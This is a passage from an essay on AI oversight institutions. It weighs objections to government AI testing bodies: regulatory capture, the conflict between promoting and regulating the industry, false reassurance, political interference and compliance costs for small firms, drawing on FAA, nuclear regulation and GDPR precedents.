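The usual reply is that having no oversight would be worse, because AI developers would then do all of their own safety checks without even the supervision that the FAA gave Boeing. Congress drew a similar conclusion after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2020 it kept the system that lets manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf but tightened it, for example by having the FAA approve those employees individually and by penalising managers who put pressure on them.

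This is a good reply to someone who wants no overseer, but a weaker one to someone who would give the job to an existing regulator, because an agency that supervises many industries depends less on the goodwill of any one of them. A legal right of access and a waiting period before staff can join developers would reduce the danger. Neither would have been enough at the FAA, which had the legal power to ground the plane and knew about the risk after the first crash.

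### Promoting an industry and overseeing it

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors revealed that the commission's leaders had played down doubts that some of its experts had about the systems. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

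Today's AI bodies have a milder version of the same conflict. The American centre is part of a department whose main purpose is economic growth, and the centre's mandate includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology. The British institute is part of a ministry that also aims to expand the AI industry. The EU's AI Office both enforces the law and supports innovation.

Transformer reports that some American lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War. Moving it to the War Department might replace one conflict of interest with another, because that department is a customer for the same models. Earlier in 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its technology for all lawful purposes.

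Completely separating safety regulation from promotion of the industry also has a drawback. An agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity has an incentive to refuse approvals. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of acting on this incentive, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that its regulation doesn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

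How separate an oversight body should be from the officials who promote AI depends on its powers. A testing institute that can't block anything loses little by sharing a ministry with them, as long as it can publish its results. A regulator that can take a model off the market has a stronger case for its own leadership and budget, because its decisions can take away something the promoters want.

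### False reassurance

People may take more risks with a model because the government has tested it. In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim and still got the government's approval would remain liable for the damage. Semafor wrote that hardly anyone expects to be able to certify a model as truly safe, because people use these models in every industry and safety tests draw on past mistakes.

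Part of this is easy to fix. A legislature can write into law that passing a government test is no defence in court. A testing body can also describe what it tested, as the British institute generally does, instead of declaring that the model passed. A statement such as "We spent 40 hours trying to get past the model's biological safeguards and failed" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "approved".

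It is harder to stop developers from relying on the government's tests. Suppose a developer's own testing catches 70% of dangerous flaws, so 30% get through. An institute then tests the model and catches half of the remaining flaws, so only 15% get through. But if the developer tests less because it knows the institute will check, and catches only 40%, then 60% of the flaws reach the institute. The institute still catches half of them, so 30% get through, the same share as before the institute existed, despite the money spent on it.

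This becomes less likely as the institute gets better at finding flaws. If it caught 90% of the flaws that reached it, only 10% would get through even if the developer stopped testing altogether. False reassurance is therefore mainly an objection to weak bodies, and a government that funds an institute too poorly to find much might do better without one. The risk of false reassurance also strengthens the case for requiring developers to keep testing, as the EU's rules do.

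Nobody seems to have measured whether developers test less when a government also tests. The big developers have reasons to keep testing, including their reputations, and a body that publishes embarrassing findings probably makes them test more.

### Political interference

The American centre's record is the best evidence for this objection. In one year, an administration removed or lost two directors, stopped most of the centre's publications and brought its staff closer to the White House. A private evaluator such as METR is less vulnerable to a change of government, although a president can still hinder it in many ways.

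Some political control is legitimate, because ministers answer to voters for how much risk the country accepts, but that does not entitle them to decide what a test found. A law could protect test findings from political interference by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the body to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline. The body could withhold secrets, but an outside judge or inspector could review what it withheld. Such protections are less secure in the United States, where recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for presidents to control agencies.

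Pressure can also come from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office would have to consider such threats before fining OpenAI. Campaigners who want the office to act early argue that its first three to six months will set the tone for years. The office has been cautious so far, though the Commission also issued no fines in the first year of enforcing its law on large online platforms.

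Having several bodies in different countries provides some protection. When the American centre stopped publishing, the British institute continued to publish results on American models. The protection is limited, because the Trump administration delayed the institute's access to some of those models for weeks.

### Costs for small firms

A safety rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, because both have to write the same documents and hire someone who understands them. A cost of €400,000 would be 4% of revenue for a company with a turnover of €10 million, but only 0.004% for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

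Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), written for the European Commission by Andrea Renda, Jane Arroyo and colleagues, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the study to argue in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that a business with a €10 million turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Some of the study's researchers replied that he had misused their figures, partly because many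 companies already had a quality management system.

All of these numbers were forecasts for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. The EU has postponed most of the rules for these uses until at least December 2027, so no record exists yet of what companies actually pay.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Just after the law took effect in 2018, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to drop the smaller ones. The number of suppliers that sites used recovered by the end of that year. So the effect on small firms was partly temporary, and it came from a law that applied to almost every business in Europe.

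Rules for frontier AI can avoid much of this by applying only to frontier developers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which costs far more than most start-ups can raise. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't reach that threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

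The EU's fines make less allowance for small companies. Because the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, the fixed sum applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million. A model developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its annual turnover, while Alphabet could never be fined more than 3%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the law requires fines to be proportionate, but a small developer's investors may still worry about the risk.

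A testing institute without legal powers costs small firms almost nothing, since taxpayers fund it and it mostly examines the largest developers' models. It can still put small firms at a disadvantage if it tests only the most famous models and big customers start asking for its results. A small developer with a safer product may then lose a sale because the institute had no time to test it.
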